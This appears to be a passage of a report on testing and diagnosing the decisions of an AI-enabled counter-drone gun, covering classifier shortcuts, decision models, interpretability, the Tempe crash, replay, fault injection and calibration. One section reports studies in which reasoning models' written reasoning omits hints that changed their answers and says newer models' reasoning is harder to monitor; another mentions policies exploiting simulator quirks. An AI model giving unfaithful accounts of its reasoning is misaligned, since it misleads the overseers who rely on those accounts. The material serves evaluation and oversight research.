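The percentages are rough. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) used two regions, target and clutter, and put clutter's share at 56% for the network MVGGNet. Li and colleagues used three regions and different test conditions, and put clutter's share for the same network at 34%. A contract that caps clutter's share at, say, 20% would have to specify the regions, the images and what testers substitute for a hidden region.

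A model made for radar did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, matched the ordinary image network's 99.1% on MSTAR, but it scored 79.2% on clutter alone, compared with 73.3% for the ordinary network.

Networks can also use the angle of view as a clue to what an object is. Shaya trained a network on images of 40 vehicle types from a radar looking down at 15 degrees, but included images at 60 degrees for only 30 of them. At 60 degrees, it recognised the other ten types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. It assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 types, apparently because it had learned to associate steep views with those types. The gun could similarly learn to mistake gulls at dusk for drones if the supplier added photographs of drones at dusk but none of gulls at dusk.

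None of these classifiers comes from a fielded weapon. But by Shaya's count the controls take only two extra training runs per setting, so a buyer could reasonably ask the gun's supplier for background-only and object-only results with every new version.

### IDA's procedure for modelling how a system decides

Testers who find that a classifier uses the background still need to predict what it will do in conditions they haven't tried. Porter and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, want testers to build a "decision model", an account of which information drives a system's choices. Their procedure is to obtain, verify, validate and accredit the model.

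Testers obtain the model in different ways depending on the system's design. For readable rules, such as the gun's count to fifteen, they can read what the designers wrote. For a neural network, they have to experiment with its inputs and outputs, using methods like those above. For a system of separate modules, they trace what information passes between the modules, then test each module alone with made-up inputs. They then test increasingly long chains of modules, working from both ends of the system, because modules that work separately may fail together.

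Before spending more money, testers should consider whether the strategy they have found could work. Porter and colleagues give the example of a car that finds the edge of the road by its painted lines. Testers can tell without a large trial that this will fail on gravel, which has no painted lines. If the gun's classifier treats any small object in open sky as a drone, testers should send it back to the supplier before testing it further.

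Verification and validation then compare the decision model's predictions with the system's behaviour, in simulation and in live tests. The aim is to prove the decision model wrong, so the choice of tests matters more than their number. Suppose testers have two candidate models of the gun's classifier:

| Test clip | Prediction if it uses shape | Prediction if it uses background |
|---|---|---|
| Drone in open sky | Drone | Drone |
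| Gull in front of trees | Bird | Bird |
| Gull in open sky | Bird | Drone |
| Drone in front of trees | Drone | Bird |

Both models predict the same results for clips like those in the first two rows, so more of these clips would not help distinguish between them. A single clip of a gull in open sky could be strong evidence against one of the models.

Testers often look for "discontinuities", places where good performance suddenly turns bad. Porter and colleagues would rather they look for places where the testers' own predictions fail. The ground often rises at the edge of a road, so a self-driving car may learn to detect the edge by that rise. At a cliff the ground doesn't rise, and the car drives off. The car is using the same method as before, which the testers had misunderstood from the start. By the same logic, an unexpected success should worry testers as much as an unexpected failure.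 Bad behaviour is easier to manage when people can predict it. If the commander knows that the gun mistakes gulls for drones in open sky, the base can require an operator to confirm each target during the migration season.

Accreditation is the judgment that a decision model is good enough for a given use. A tester who wants to predict results between two test conditions needs more detail than a commander deciding whether to switch the gun on. Porter and colleagues would express the quality of the match as a probability for each set of conditions instead of a single pass or fail.

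The procedure is circular, as Porter and colleagues acknowledge. A simulation has to reproduce the factors that matter to the system, but testers run it partly to find out what those factors are. Testers can avoid this problem for the gun's classifier by using real film. Film is not enough for a drone that moves to get a better view of an ambiguous object, because the drone's movements determine what it sees next. Porter and colleagues suggest alternating between simulation and limited live trials, using each to correct the other, which is sensible but slow. They illustrate the procedure with cars and a toy vision system, not with results from a weapon.

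### Learned control policies

Explaining a policy learned through reinforcement learning is harder than explaining a single classification, because each action affects what happens next. If mismatches were unrelated, a surrogate that matches the policy on 98% of individual steps would match it on 50 steps in a row only about 36% of the time. After the first mismatch, the surrogate may also reach situations that the policy never would.

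Reward decomposition takes a different approach. During training, a policy learns to estimate the total future reward of each action. Engineers can have it estimate each part of the reward separately and add the parts to get the total. Suppose the gun's policy compares two drones:

| Part of the reward | Drone 2 | Drone 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the fuel store | 6.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
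| Saving ammunition | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Keeping clear of crewed aircraft | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Total | 6.5 | 6.3 | +0.2 |

The policy chooses drone 2 by a small margin, because of the fuel store. The commander may not like that this choice means a worse result for crewed aircraft. If the policy always picks the highest total, these numbers determine the choice. But in some designs, one network picks the action and another estimates the reward, so the breakdown may not match the reason for the choice. Even a faithful breakdown doesn't show why the policy valued the fuel store at 6.0, or whether that estimate is right.

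In 2024 Emre Saldiran and colleagues used reward decomposition in simulated close air combat to show which parts of the reward drove an agent's choices in different situations. In 2025 Ardian Selmonaj and colleagues adapted several explanation methods to teams of simulated aircraft. Both projects explained behaviour inside a simulator, and a policy may have learned to exploit quirks that don't exist in real flight. Explanations can sometimes expose this. Porter and colleagues report that researchers in a Pentagon programme on explainable AI found strategies in game-playing systems that obviously would not work outside the training set.

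### Language models that state their reasons

A supplier might offer a seemingly simpler option, a language model that writes a sentence such as "selected because of four rotors" on the operator's screen. If the language model receives only the image and the classifier's result, it has no access to the classifier's reasons, so it can only write a plausible caption. A more interesting case is a language model that makes the decision itself and writes out its reasoning first, called a chain of thought.

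To test such reasoning, researchers ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives an example in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

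In 2025 Anthropic researchers ran this test on reasoning models, including the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Later papers give different figures for how often the models acknowledged the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports less than 20% of the time, while *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites rates as low as 25% for some types of hint. On either figure, an investigator who relied on the written reasoning would often have missed the real cause.

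*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three models that write out their reasoning were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, although the study used only one type of hint. Faithfulness also seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. It also cites work from 2026 in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

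A network can classify a small image in a single pass, without any written reasoning, so the reasoning in a caption about a drone may play no part in the decision. Testers can check by inserting an error into the reasoning, such as by changing "four rotors" to "two wings", and letting the model continue. If it still selects the object, the stated reason probably wasn't needed.

Written reasoning may be less useful with the newest models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

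### Interpretability in December 2026

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained models, and many once hoped to explain a model's mechanisms completely. Two leading teams have since turned to more immediate problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes the change at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's team announced a similar shift on December 3, 2026. Lindsey, who wrote Anthropic's announcement, says that fully explaining the mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some monitors on tools that do this but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

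Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one of these tools. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns a set of internal values into a written description, and the other tries to recover the values from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery. If $h$ is the original set of values, $\hat{h}$ the recovered set and $\bar{h}$ the average, the measure of success is

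$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

A perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The versions in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions left out a fair amount of information.

That formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Their general theme is usually right, but some contain details that are plainly false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the descriptions identify causes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" throughout the description, then used the second model to convert the change into an adjustment of the internal values. The edit worked about half the time.

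The tool has also helped find a real fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which prompts had been translated into English but their answers had not. In a test on a model with a planted fault, AI agents with the tool found the root cause more often than agents without it.

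The gun's investigators could not use this tool on their classifier, because it relies on a copy of the model under study to write text, and the classifier doesn't produce text. Work on individual neurons, the units that make up a network's layers, is more relevant. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older image network were easy to interpret. Changing the architecture, while keeping the size and training data the same, made 99–100% of them easy to interpret. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. If it holds up, a buyer could ask for a classifier whose neurons people can interpret, but the supplier would have to choose that architecture before training. Testers would still have to switch off the "open sky" neuron and see whether the gull's score fell.

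For a narrow question, such as whether the gun's classifier has detected open sky, a trained probe probably works better than readable neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons in language models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

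### Explanation or tested reliability

Some lawyers hope that explanations will help show whether a weapon's use is lawful. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. In *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Salmanowitz (2018) argues that an explanation would show people the limits of a weapon's ability to distinguish targets, though it would not improve that ability. Commanders could check that the weapon had considered the right factors, operators could notice early mistakes, and responsibility would be easier to trace to whoever had delegated the task.

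The opposing view is that a weapon's record in tests matters more than an explanation of how it works. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019, about medicine. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. By the same argument, a classifier for the gun that almost never mistakes a gull for a drone is better than one that often does but whose mistakes can be explained. People are also poor at explaining themselves. Porter and colleagues note that humans lack access to much of the information behind their own decisions.

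Salmanowitz's argument depends on explanations being faithful, and the evidence since 2018 mostly counts against assuming that they are. The article suggests that a weapon might engage only if its explanation met certain criteria. If the explanation were unfaithful, this could be worse than having no check. The gun could fire at a gull because of the sky, produce an explanation that cites rotors, and pass the check. An investigator who believed the explanation might then blame the wrong person.

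The medical comparison has a weakness too. Patients in a drug trial can resemble the patients who will later take the drug, whereas an enemy looks for situations that a weapon's tests didn't cover. People can usually predict what human soldiers will do, even though soldiers can't fully explain themselves. Classifiers are harder to predict, because two with the same test score may depend on completely different things. In Shaya's experiment, the network that saw whole images was 96.8% accurate on held-out images from its training scenes but 22.8% accurate in new scenes, and no one could have predicted that drop from the first score alone.

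Test results should therefore decide whether the gun enters service, and explanations are most useful for choosing the tests. Three thousand error-free trials with gulls in front of trees put the error rate below about 0.1%, but only in that setting. If edited images show that the classifier depends on the background, three hundred error-free trials in open sky are better evidence about the runway, even though they only put the error rate there below about 1%.

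## Find the cause of a wrong decision

If the gun selects a gull because its tracking software confused the gull with a drone, even a perfect explanation of the drone score won't reveal the error. Investigators first have to find out which part of the system went wrong. A bad result also doesn't always mean there was a fault. Porter and colleagues point out that no decision method succeeds every time, so testers must determine whether a failure was bad luck with a good method or the predictable result of a poor one. Adding training photographs without knowing the cause may leave the problem unfixed and break something that worked.

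### Four distinctions

Sparrow and colleagues narrow the search with four distinctions, each of which calls for different evidence.

Investigators compare the saved images with the world model to determine whether perception or reasoning failed. If an image shows a gull but the matching entry is "drone", perception failed. Reasoning failed if every entry was right but the gun joined the gull's entries to a drone's track. Some wrong entries are harmless because the mission determines how accurate a world model has to be, so investigators should check whether correcting the entry would have changed the action.

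To find out whether a wrong decision came from bad tracking data or a bad selection rule, investigators compare the logged tracks with the film, then look at the options the gun rejected. Suppose the gun picked a drone that was drifting away while another closed on the fuel store. If the log shows both directions correctly, the selection rule is at fault, but if it reverses them, the rule may be fine.

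If a world model is incorrect, part of it won't match the film or another independent record. An incomplete model, such as the gun's when it had no field for the base's own drones, may match every record, so investigators have to look for a missing fact that would have changed the decision. Sometimes the model has the right kind of fact but in too little detail. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a car that has to judge its brakes. Knowing that it has been raining for half an hour is more useful than knowing that it rained in the past week. Repairing such gaps may require a new sensor, so it helps to find them early.

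Testers can't tell from the log alone whether a bad algorithm or bad training data caused a wrong decision. They can compare the images that the model got wrong, which are in the log, with the training photographs in the lineage record. They can then retrain the same network on better photographs and train a different network on the old ones. If the better photographs reduce the errors and the different network doesn't, the training data were the problem.

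Rare objects make this harder. If the supplier has 4,000 photographs of birds but only 40 of crewed aircraft, it might copy each of the 40 a hundred times to balance the set. A random split would then put copies of the same photograph in both the training and test sets, much as it does with neighbouring frames of film. A network that has only memorised the 40 photographs will pass, and investigators will not be able to tell from the test whether the algorithm or the data need work.

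### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This civilian case is useful because armed forces rarely publish such detailed traces, and because the car's software did much the same job as the gun's. It had to detect, classify and track an object and choose an action while a human operator supervised.

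The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected the pedestrian first, and all later detections came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
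| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case the alarm was false. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

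The predicted paths point to the design fault, because the prediction went back to "static" almost every time the classification changed. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions, and it could not calculate a speed from a single position. When a classification lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians aiming to cross away from a crosswalk.

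Radar had detected her 4.4 seconds before the emergency began, and the system reported no sensor failures. With maximum braking, the car could have stopped from 44 mph in about 2.1 seconds, so the software lost the time it needed while it repeatedly restarted her track. If the log had started with the emergency, it would have looked as if the system had failed to see her in the dark.

The crash involved several of the faults that Sparrow and colleagues distinguish. Perception produced the wrong classification, reasoning did not use the history, and the world model was incomplete because it had no goal for someone crossing mid-block. The rule that delayed braking was arguably also a bad choice. An investigator who stopped at the first fault would have asked Uber for a better classifier and left the other three faults in place.

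Sparrow and colleagues offered four possible explanations before the NTSB had finished its investigation. The software might have mistaken the woman for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged her position. It might also have expected her to be out of the way in time, or recognised the danger and left it to the driver. The last is close to what happened in the final 1.2 seconds, but none of the four includes the lost history, which even experts could not have worked out from the outcome.

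The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while looking at a phone as the probable cause, rather than the design fault. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Investigators can use a log to find a fault in the software, but they may still be unable to tell from it how much of the accident to attribute to that fault.

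### Replay and changing one input at a time

In a replay, testers feed recorded inputs to the same software and check that it produces the same outputs. They then change only one thing and see whether the wrong decision disappears.

Uber's replay after the crash changed too many things at once to isolate the cause of the error. The company ran the crash data through its software from September 2018, which kept an object's history after reclassification but also contained other changes. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because it recognised her as a pedestrian so early, the replay may hardly have tested the new handling of history. Running the old software with only that change would have been a cleaner experiment.

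For a system built in stages, Porter and colleagues suggest working backwards from the wrong action. Testers could start by giving the gun's selection rule the correct tracks and scores. If it still selects the gull, the rule is at fault. If it doesn't, they restore the recorded scores and correct only the tracks, then restore the recorded tracks and correct only the scores. Once they know which stage produced the error, they can vary the inputs to that stage.

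*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automates a similar search for the causes of driving accidents and tests it on 144 simulated cases. In one, a car stops for no apparent reason in a roundabout. The software replays the accident and removes objects from the scene until the car keeps going, which happens when a red truck ahead is removed. It then compares the messages between modules in the runs with and without the truck, identifies the module where they first differ, and changes only that module's settings. This saves a lot of time, because one widely used driving system has more than 1,100 settings.

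In the roundabout, a learned model had estimated the need to brake at about 0.2, probably because the truck looked a little like a red traffic light. The car braked because this exceeded its threshold of 0.1. When Feng and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.5, the car drove on, while raising the speed limit made no difference. They concluded that the threshold was probably misconfigured, but a threshold of 0.5 might also make the car run a real red light. The replay shows that changing the threshold prevents this accident, but not that the threshold was wrong. The fault could equally be in the model that reacted to a truck. After a repair, testers should replay cases that the system used to get right, as well as the failure.

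Testers can also remove objects to measure how much each one matters. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) describes removing one object at a time from a driving simulation and recording how the car's driving changes. For the gun, testers could erase a second bird from the film and see whether the first bird's track changes.

When the recording leaves an input uncertain, testers can try a range of values. Volvo simulated 20 combinations of walking speed and crossing angle to find out whether its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, would have helped in Tempe. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the result is probably optimistic.

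### Fault injection through a test user interface

Testers can also cause failures on purpose. The 2025 Department of Defense guidebook recommends a test user interface, a set of controls that lets testers create scenarios, alter sensor readings, inject software faults and override control algorithms while the system records what happens. With the gun's trigger disconnected, testers could freeze the camera image for half a second, swap two track numbers, or set the drone score of a gull to 0.95, then check whether the rest of the gun detected the fault.

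Porter and colleagues suggest that when a system's stages exchange readable labels, testers can relabel a friendly aircraft as an enemy one after the perception stage. A base could use one of its own drones to test the gun's selection rule this way.

Fault injection can support a diagnosis but can't prove it. If swapping two tracks produces the same log as the real incident, a swap could have caused the incident, but so could any other fault that leaves the same entries. Testers should also inject the other possible faults and look for a log entry that differs.

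Testers can also use the interface to plant the faults that investigators must find to reach their pass mark, but they can plant only the faults they think of. In the Tempe crash, the software was working as its designers intended, so a search for malfunctions would have found nothing.

The guidebook warns that such an interface can be expensive and that injected events may not capture the complexity of real ones. For example, testers can inject a frozen image more easily than the effect of salt slowly building up on a lens. Porter and colleagues add that an enemy might get into the system through a channel for injecting data. The guidebook calls for secure access controls, interlocks and an emergency stop. Removing the interface before the gun enters service would be safer still, if testers can show that this doesn't change how the gun behaves.

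### An invented case: the gun selects a gull at dusk

In this invented example, the gun runs the compressed model Q31, which the supplier trained with 2,000 extra photographs of gulls against open sky. One evening the gun selects a gull as a target, and the operator stops the shot with 1.4 seconds left. A drone had crossed the gull's path six seconds before the selection.

There are four candidate causes.

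| Cause | Log entries that would point to it | Replay that would test it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera blurred the gull | Long exposure time, smeared images | Add the same blur to sharp images of gulls | Shorten the exposure or fit a more sensitive camera |
| The classifier reacts to open sky | High drone scores on sharp images of a gull | Put the same gull in front of trees | Improve the training photographs and retrain |
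| The tracker confused the gull with the drone | Images change from drone to gull under one track number | Rerun the tracker with the correct match | Change the matching rule |
| The selection rule was wrong | A threshold below 0.90, or a count that did not reset | Feed the logged scores to the rule with the approved settings | Restore the settings or correct the code |

The log rules out two possible causes. The threshold was 0.90, the count started from zero, and all fifteen drone scores were between 0.91 and 0.95, so the rule worked as written. The saved images show the gull in all fifteen frames, so the tracker had not carried over the drone's count.

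That leaves the camera and the classifier. The log shows that the camera had lengthened its exposure from 2 milliseconds at noon to 12 at dusk, and the images look slightly smeared. The camera may therefore be the cause, though most people would suspect the classifier after the earlier trouble with gulls.

Testers first run the saved images through Q31 unchanged and get the same scores as the gun, so they can trust the replay. They then replace the sky behind the gull with trees. Its drone score in a typical frame falls only from 0.93 to 0.92, so the sky is not the main cause. They also take a sharp image of a gull, shot at noon, with a drone score of 0.08. Darkening it to match the evening light raises the score to 0.10, while blurring it to match a 12-millisecond exposure raises it to 0.91. To check that this gull is not unusual, they repeat the test on sharp images of 40 others. After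 blurring, 34 score above 0.90, compared with one before.

The blur caused the high scores, and engineers could repair the gun in more than one way. Sparrow and colleagues sort shortcomings into those that engineers can fix outright, those they can reduce only by making something else worse, and those that users have to live with. Shortening the exposure to 4 milliseconds would be a trade-off, because the camera would collect a third as much light and the gun might miss dark drones. Adding blurred gulls to the training photographs might fix the problem outright, if the blurred images still contain enough information to tell a gull from a drone. Showing the images to people is a quick way to check. Retraining is worth a try if they can tell the difference, but otherwise the buyer may need a better camera.

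A retrained model would need new tests, so the base needs a temporary measure, such as requiring the operator to confirm every target after sunset. If the investigators had blamed the sky again, the supplier would probably have added more daytime images of gulls to the training data, and the gun would have kept selecting gulls at dusk.

### When replay fails

Many systems are less repeatable than the gun's classifier. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) lists causes including rounding in calculations, the order in which a computer runs its tasks, delays in messages between components, and control policies that choose actions partly at random. It cites a study of simulated driving in which up to 74% of tests gave inconsistent results in some configurations.

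Testers can learn little from a single replay of such a system. Suppose a fault makes the gun select the gull in 10% of replays. If testers make a change that does nothing, they still have a 35% chance of seeing ten clean replays in a row, because $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. They need 29 clean replays to bring that chance below 5%.

Shortening the recording can help. Delta debugging removes parts of an input and keeps the shorter version whenever it still produces the failure. It stops when removing any one remaining part would make the failure disappear. In their adaptation of this older method, Valle and colleagues run each version several times and compare the results statistically. They tried this on a lift system, a small wheeled robot and a robot arm. The shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, apparently because they left out events that added only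 random variation.

Missing state is another common problem. A clip that starts after two tracks have swapped will not reproduce the swap. In Tempe, a replay that started 1.2 seconds before the impact would have hidden the fault, because the old and new software would both have lacked the earlier history. *CounterPlay* (2026) describes a way to train driving policies by retrying their failures. A proper restart needs the state of the simulator and every driver's memory, so the method saves both at regular intervals. It restarts from the last saved moment at which the policy's own estimate of success was still high. An investigator could use the same rule to choose where to start looking in a long log.

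A recording also stays the same when testers change a decision. If they make the gun turn half a second earlier, the recorded drone will fly the same path, although a real one might have swerved. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) limits such what-if questions to about a second after the change, because human drivers take about that long to respond. An automated drone may respond faster, so the limit for the gun could be shorter.

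Beyond that limit, testers need a simulator that can model the reaction, but different simulators can give different results. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a case where the same lane-keeping software, on the same road, passed in one simulator and failed in two others. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that even within one popular driving simulator, CARLA, repeated tests with identical starting conditions gave significantly different results. If a diagnosis depends on a simulated reaction, testers should repeat the test in a second simulator and confirm the main result with a live trial.

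Changing one thing at a time can also miss a fault that appears only when two components act together. Suppose the camera sometimes delivers a frame 20 milliseconds late, and the tracker confuses objects only when a late frame arrives while two of them are crossing. Testing the tracker with frames that arrive on time won't reveal the fault, and neither will testing the camera with a single object. Testers have to try combinations, starting with components that exchange data directly. The repair may still be small. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 robot software bugs in which failures often involved several components even though the fix was in a single file.

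## Choose measures that can be watched during operation

The investigators who traced the gull incident at dusk to a blurred image had saved film and plenty of time, but the commander needed to know that same evening that the gun had become less reliable. Nobody at the base can calculate the gun's error rate live, because that requires knowing what each object really was. The gun's software can instead track proxy measures, which are quantities that tend to change when accuracy does. Some popular proxies hardly change when a classifier fails. All figures for the gun below are invented.

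### Precision, recall and rare drones

Precision is the share of the gun's selections that are drones, and recall is the share of drones that the gun selects. Suppose the gun follows 10,000 tracks in a month, and 1% of them are drones. It selects 95% of the drones and 1% of the other tracks.

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

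Precision is 95 out of 194, or about 49%, so roughly half of the gun's selections are wrong. The false-positive rate is only 1%, but it applies to 99 other objects for every drone. Accuracy, the share of all tracks that the gun gets right, does not reveal this problem, because it is 98.96% here and would be 99% for a gun that never selected anything. In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense makes the same point with a model that always predicts no terrorist attack, which is almost perfectly accurate but useless.

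Precision also depends on what share of the objects in the sky are drones. On a test range where half are drones, the same gun would have a precision of 99%, and the supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. The buyer should instead ask for recall and the false-positive rate, then work out the precision for its own base.

A clean test doesn't settle the matter either. By the $3/n$ rule, 300 trials without a failure let testers be 95% confident only that the false-positive rate is below about 1%. The exact limit is the rate $p$ at which a clean run of 300 has a 5% chance:

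$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

At a rate of 1%, the gun would still make 99 wrong selections a month.

Reviewers can measure precision afterwards by watching film of the 194 selections. Recall is much harder to measure, because the five missed drones are among the other 9,806 tracks, and a random sample of 300 has an 86% chance of containing none of them. The base would do better to fly its own drones past the gun at unannounced times, with the trigger disconnected, and count how many the gun selects.

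Reviewers can also learn more from a small number of checked tracks by combining them with unchecked ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones, using one labelled case for every 15 unlabelled in its experiments. In general, software estimates the error rate on all tracks, and the checked sample is used to correct that estimate. If the software estimates 2% overall, but 1% on a checked sample where reviewers find 4%, adding the three-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 5%. This is good enough to detect a slow decline in performance, but the result comes too late for a commander making decisions that night.

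### What the gun can watch live

| Proxy measure | What the software computes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The highest class score, averaged over recent tracks | Scores can stay high for unfamiliar objects |
| Disagreement | How much several models differ on the same image | Models with the same training share mistakes |
| Distance from training data | How unusual the classifier's internal values are | Harmless changes can look large and dangerous ones small |
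| Sensor health | Exposure, blur, dropped frames, temperature | A healthy camera can still film something new |
| Override rate | The share of selections that the operator stops | Inattentive operators stop nothing |

Sensor health is the simplest of these measures and probably the first a buyer should ask for. In the dusk incident, the longer exposure time would have given a warning, but the confidence score did not. Testers can blur sharp images of gulls by increasing amounts, find the exposure time at which the drone scores start to climb, and set an alarm just below it.

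An August 2023 article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine recommends recording how far people act on a system's output. For the gun, this measure is the override rate. If 99 of 194 selections are wrong, as in the figures above, attentive operators should stop about 51% of all selections. If they stop only 20, at least 79 wrong selections have gone through. A falling override rate could mean that the gun has improved or that operators have stopped checking, and the commander can tell which only from the reviewers' count.

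### Calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. Of all the images on which the classifier's highest score is about 0.9, it should label about 90% correctly. To measure the mismatch, testers sort labelled images into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$ECE = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

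Here $n_b$ is the number of images in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the share that the model labelled correctly, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is its average confidence.

| Images in bin | Average confidence | Labelled correctly | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 74% | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| 700 | 0.95 | 91% | 0.04 | 0.028 |

The calibration error is 0.045, so the scores are off by 4.5 percentage points on average. Even a small average error can hide a serious problem with one class. Suppose the classifier labelled 650 of the 700 images in the last bin "bird", 622 of them correctly, and the other 50 "drone", only 15 of them correctly. Accuracy across the bin would still be 91%, but for "drone", the one label that makes the gun fire, a confidence of 0.95 would mean a 30% chance of being right. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026)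 report in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that unequal class sizes often make overconfidence worse, so they calibrate each class separately.

The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the inputs to the softmax by a constant that engineers choose to make the scores fit labelled data. With a constant of 2, the drone whose inputs were 4.0, 1.2 and 0.1 scores 0.72 instead of 0.925. Engineers would have to lower the gun's threshold of 0.90, or the gun would ignore that drone.

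Calibration can also fail when only the mix of objects changes. If half the test images show drones, and the scores are calibrated on those images, a drone score of 0.95 means the odds are 19 to 1 that the object is a drone. At the base, where there are 99 other objects for every drone, the same score means odds of 19 to 99, or a 16% chance.

### Why confidence can stay high

When present conditions differ from those in training, which is called distribution shift, a classifier's confidence often stays high even though its accuracy has fallen. A classifier learns the features that separate its classes, and its confidence reflects how strongly an image shows them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that confidently mislabels an aeroplane because the aeroplane has some feature that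 separates cats from dogs.

An unusual object can score higher than a typical one. If it shows the drone features twice as strongly as the drone above, the three numbers double to 8.0, 2.4 and 0.2, and its drone score is 0.996, compared with 0.925 for that drone. The score depends only on the boundary between drones and birds, and this object is further from that boundary, although it may also be further from anything in the training photographs.

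Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, measured the effect using real radar echoes from the sea. As the sea changed, the detectors made more errors, but their confidence often stayed high. When a detector only had to decide whether a target was present, five methods of estimating its error rate from its confidence were off by 27 to 32 percentage points on average. The estimates were generally too low, and they were least accurate when the detector was performing badly, which is when an operator most needs a warning.

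Zang and colleagues propose comparing the detector's outputs with the proportions of each class in its training data. This cut the average error to between 2 and 4 points, or 6 to 10 points with five classes. That is a large improvement, but an air defence unit should be wary of the method. If 1% of the training tracks were drones, and the gun correctly and confidently labelled 10% of tracks as drones during an attack, the method would give an error rate of about 9% even though every label was right. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes can also cancel out. If the classifier labels 50 gulls as drones and 50 drones as gulls, the proportions don't change and the method detects no errors.

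Every method of this kind relies on an assumption about what has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one common approach, which gives more weight to test results from conditions that have become more frequent. If a third of the test images were dark but two thirds of tonight's are, the results on dark images count double. This works only if a dark image with a given appearance is as likely to show a drone as it was during testing. An enemy could break this assumption by building a drone shaped like a gull.

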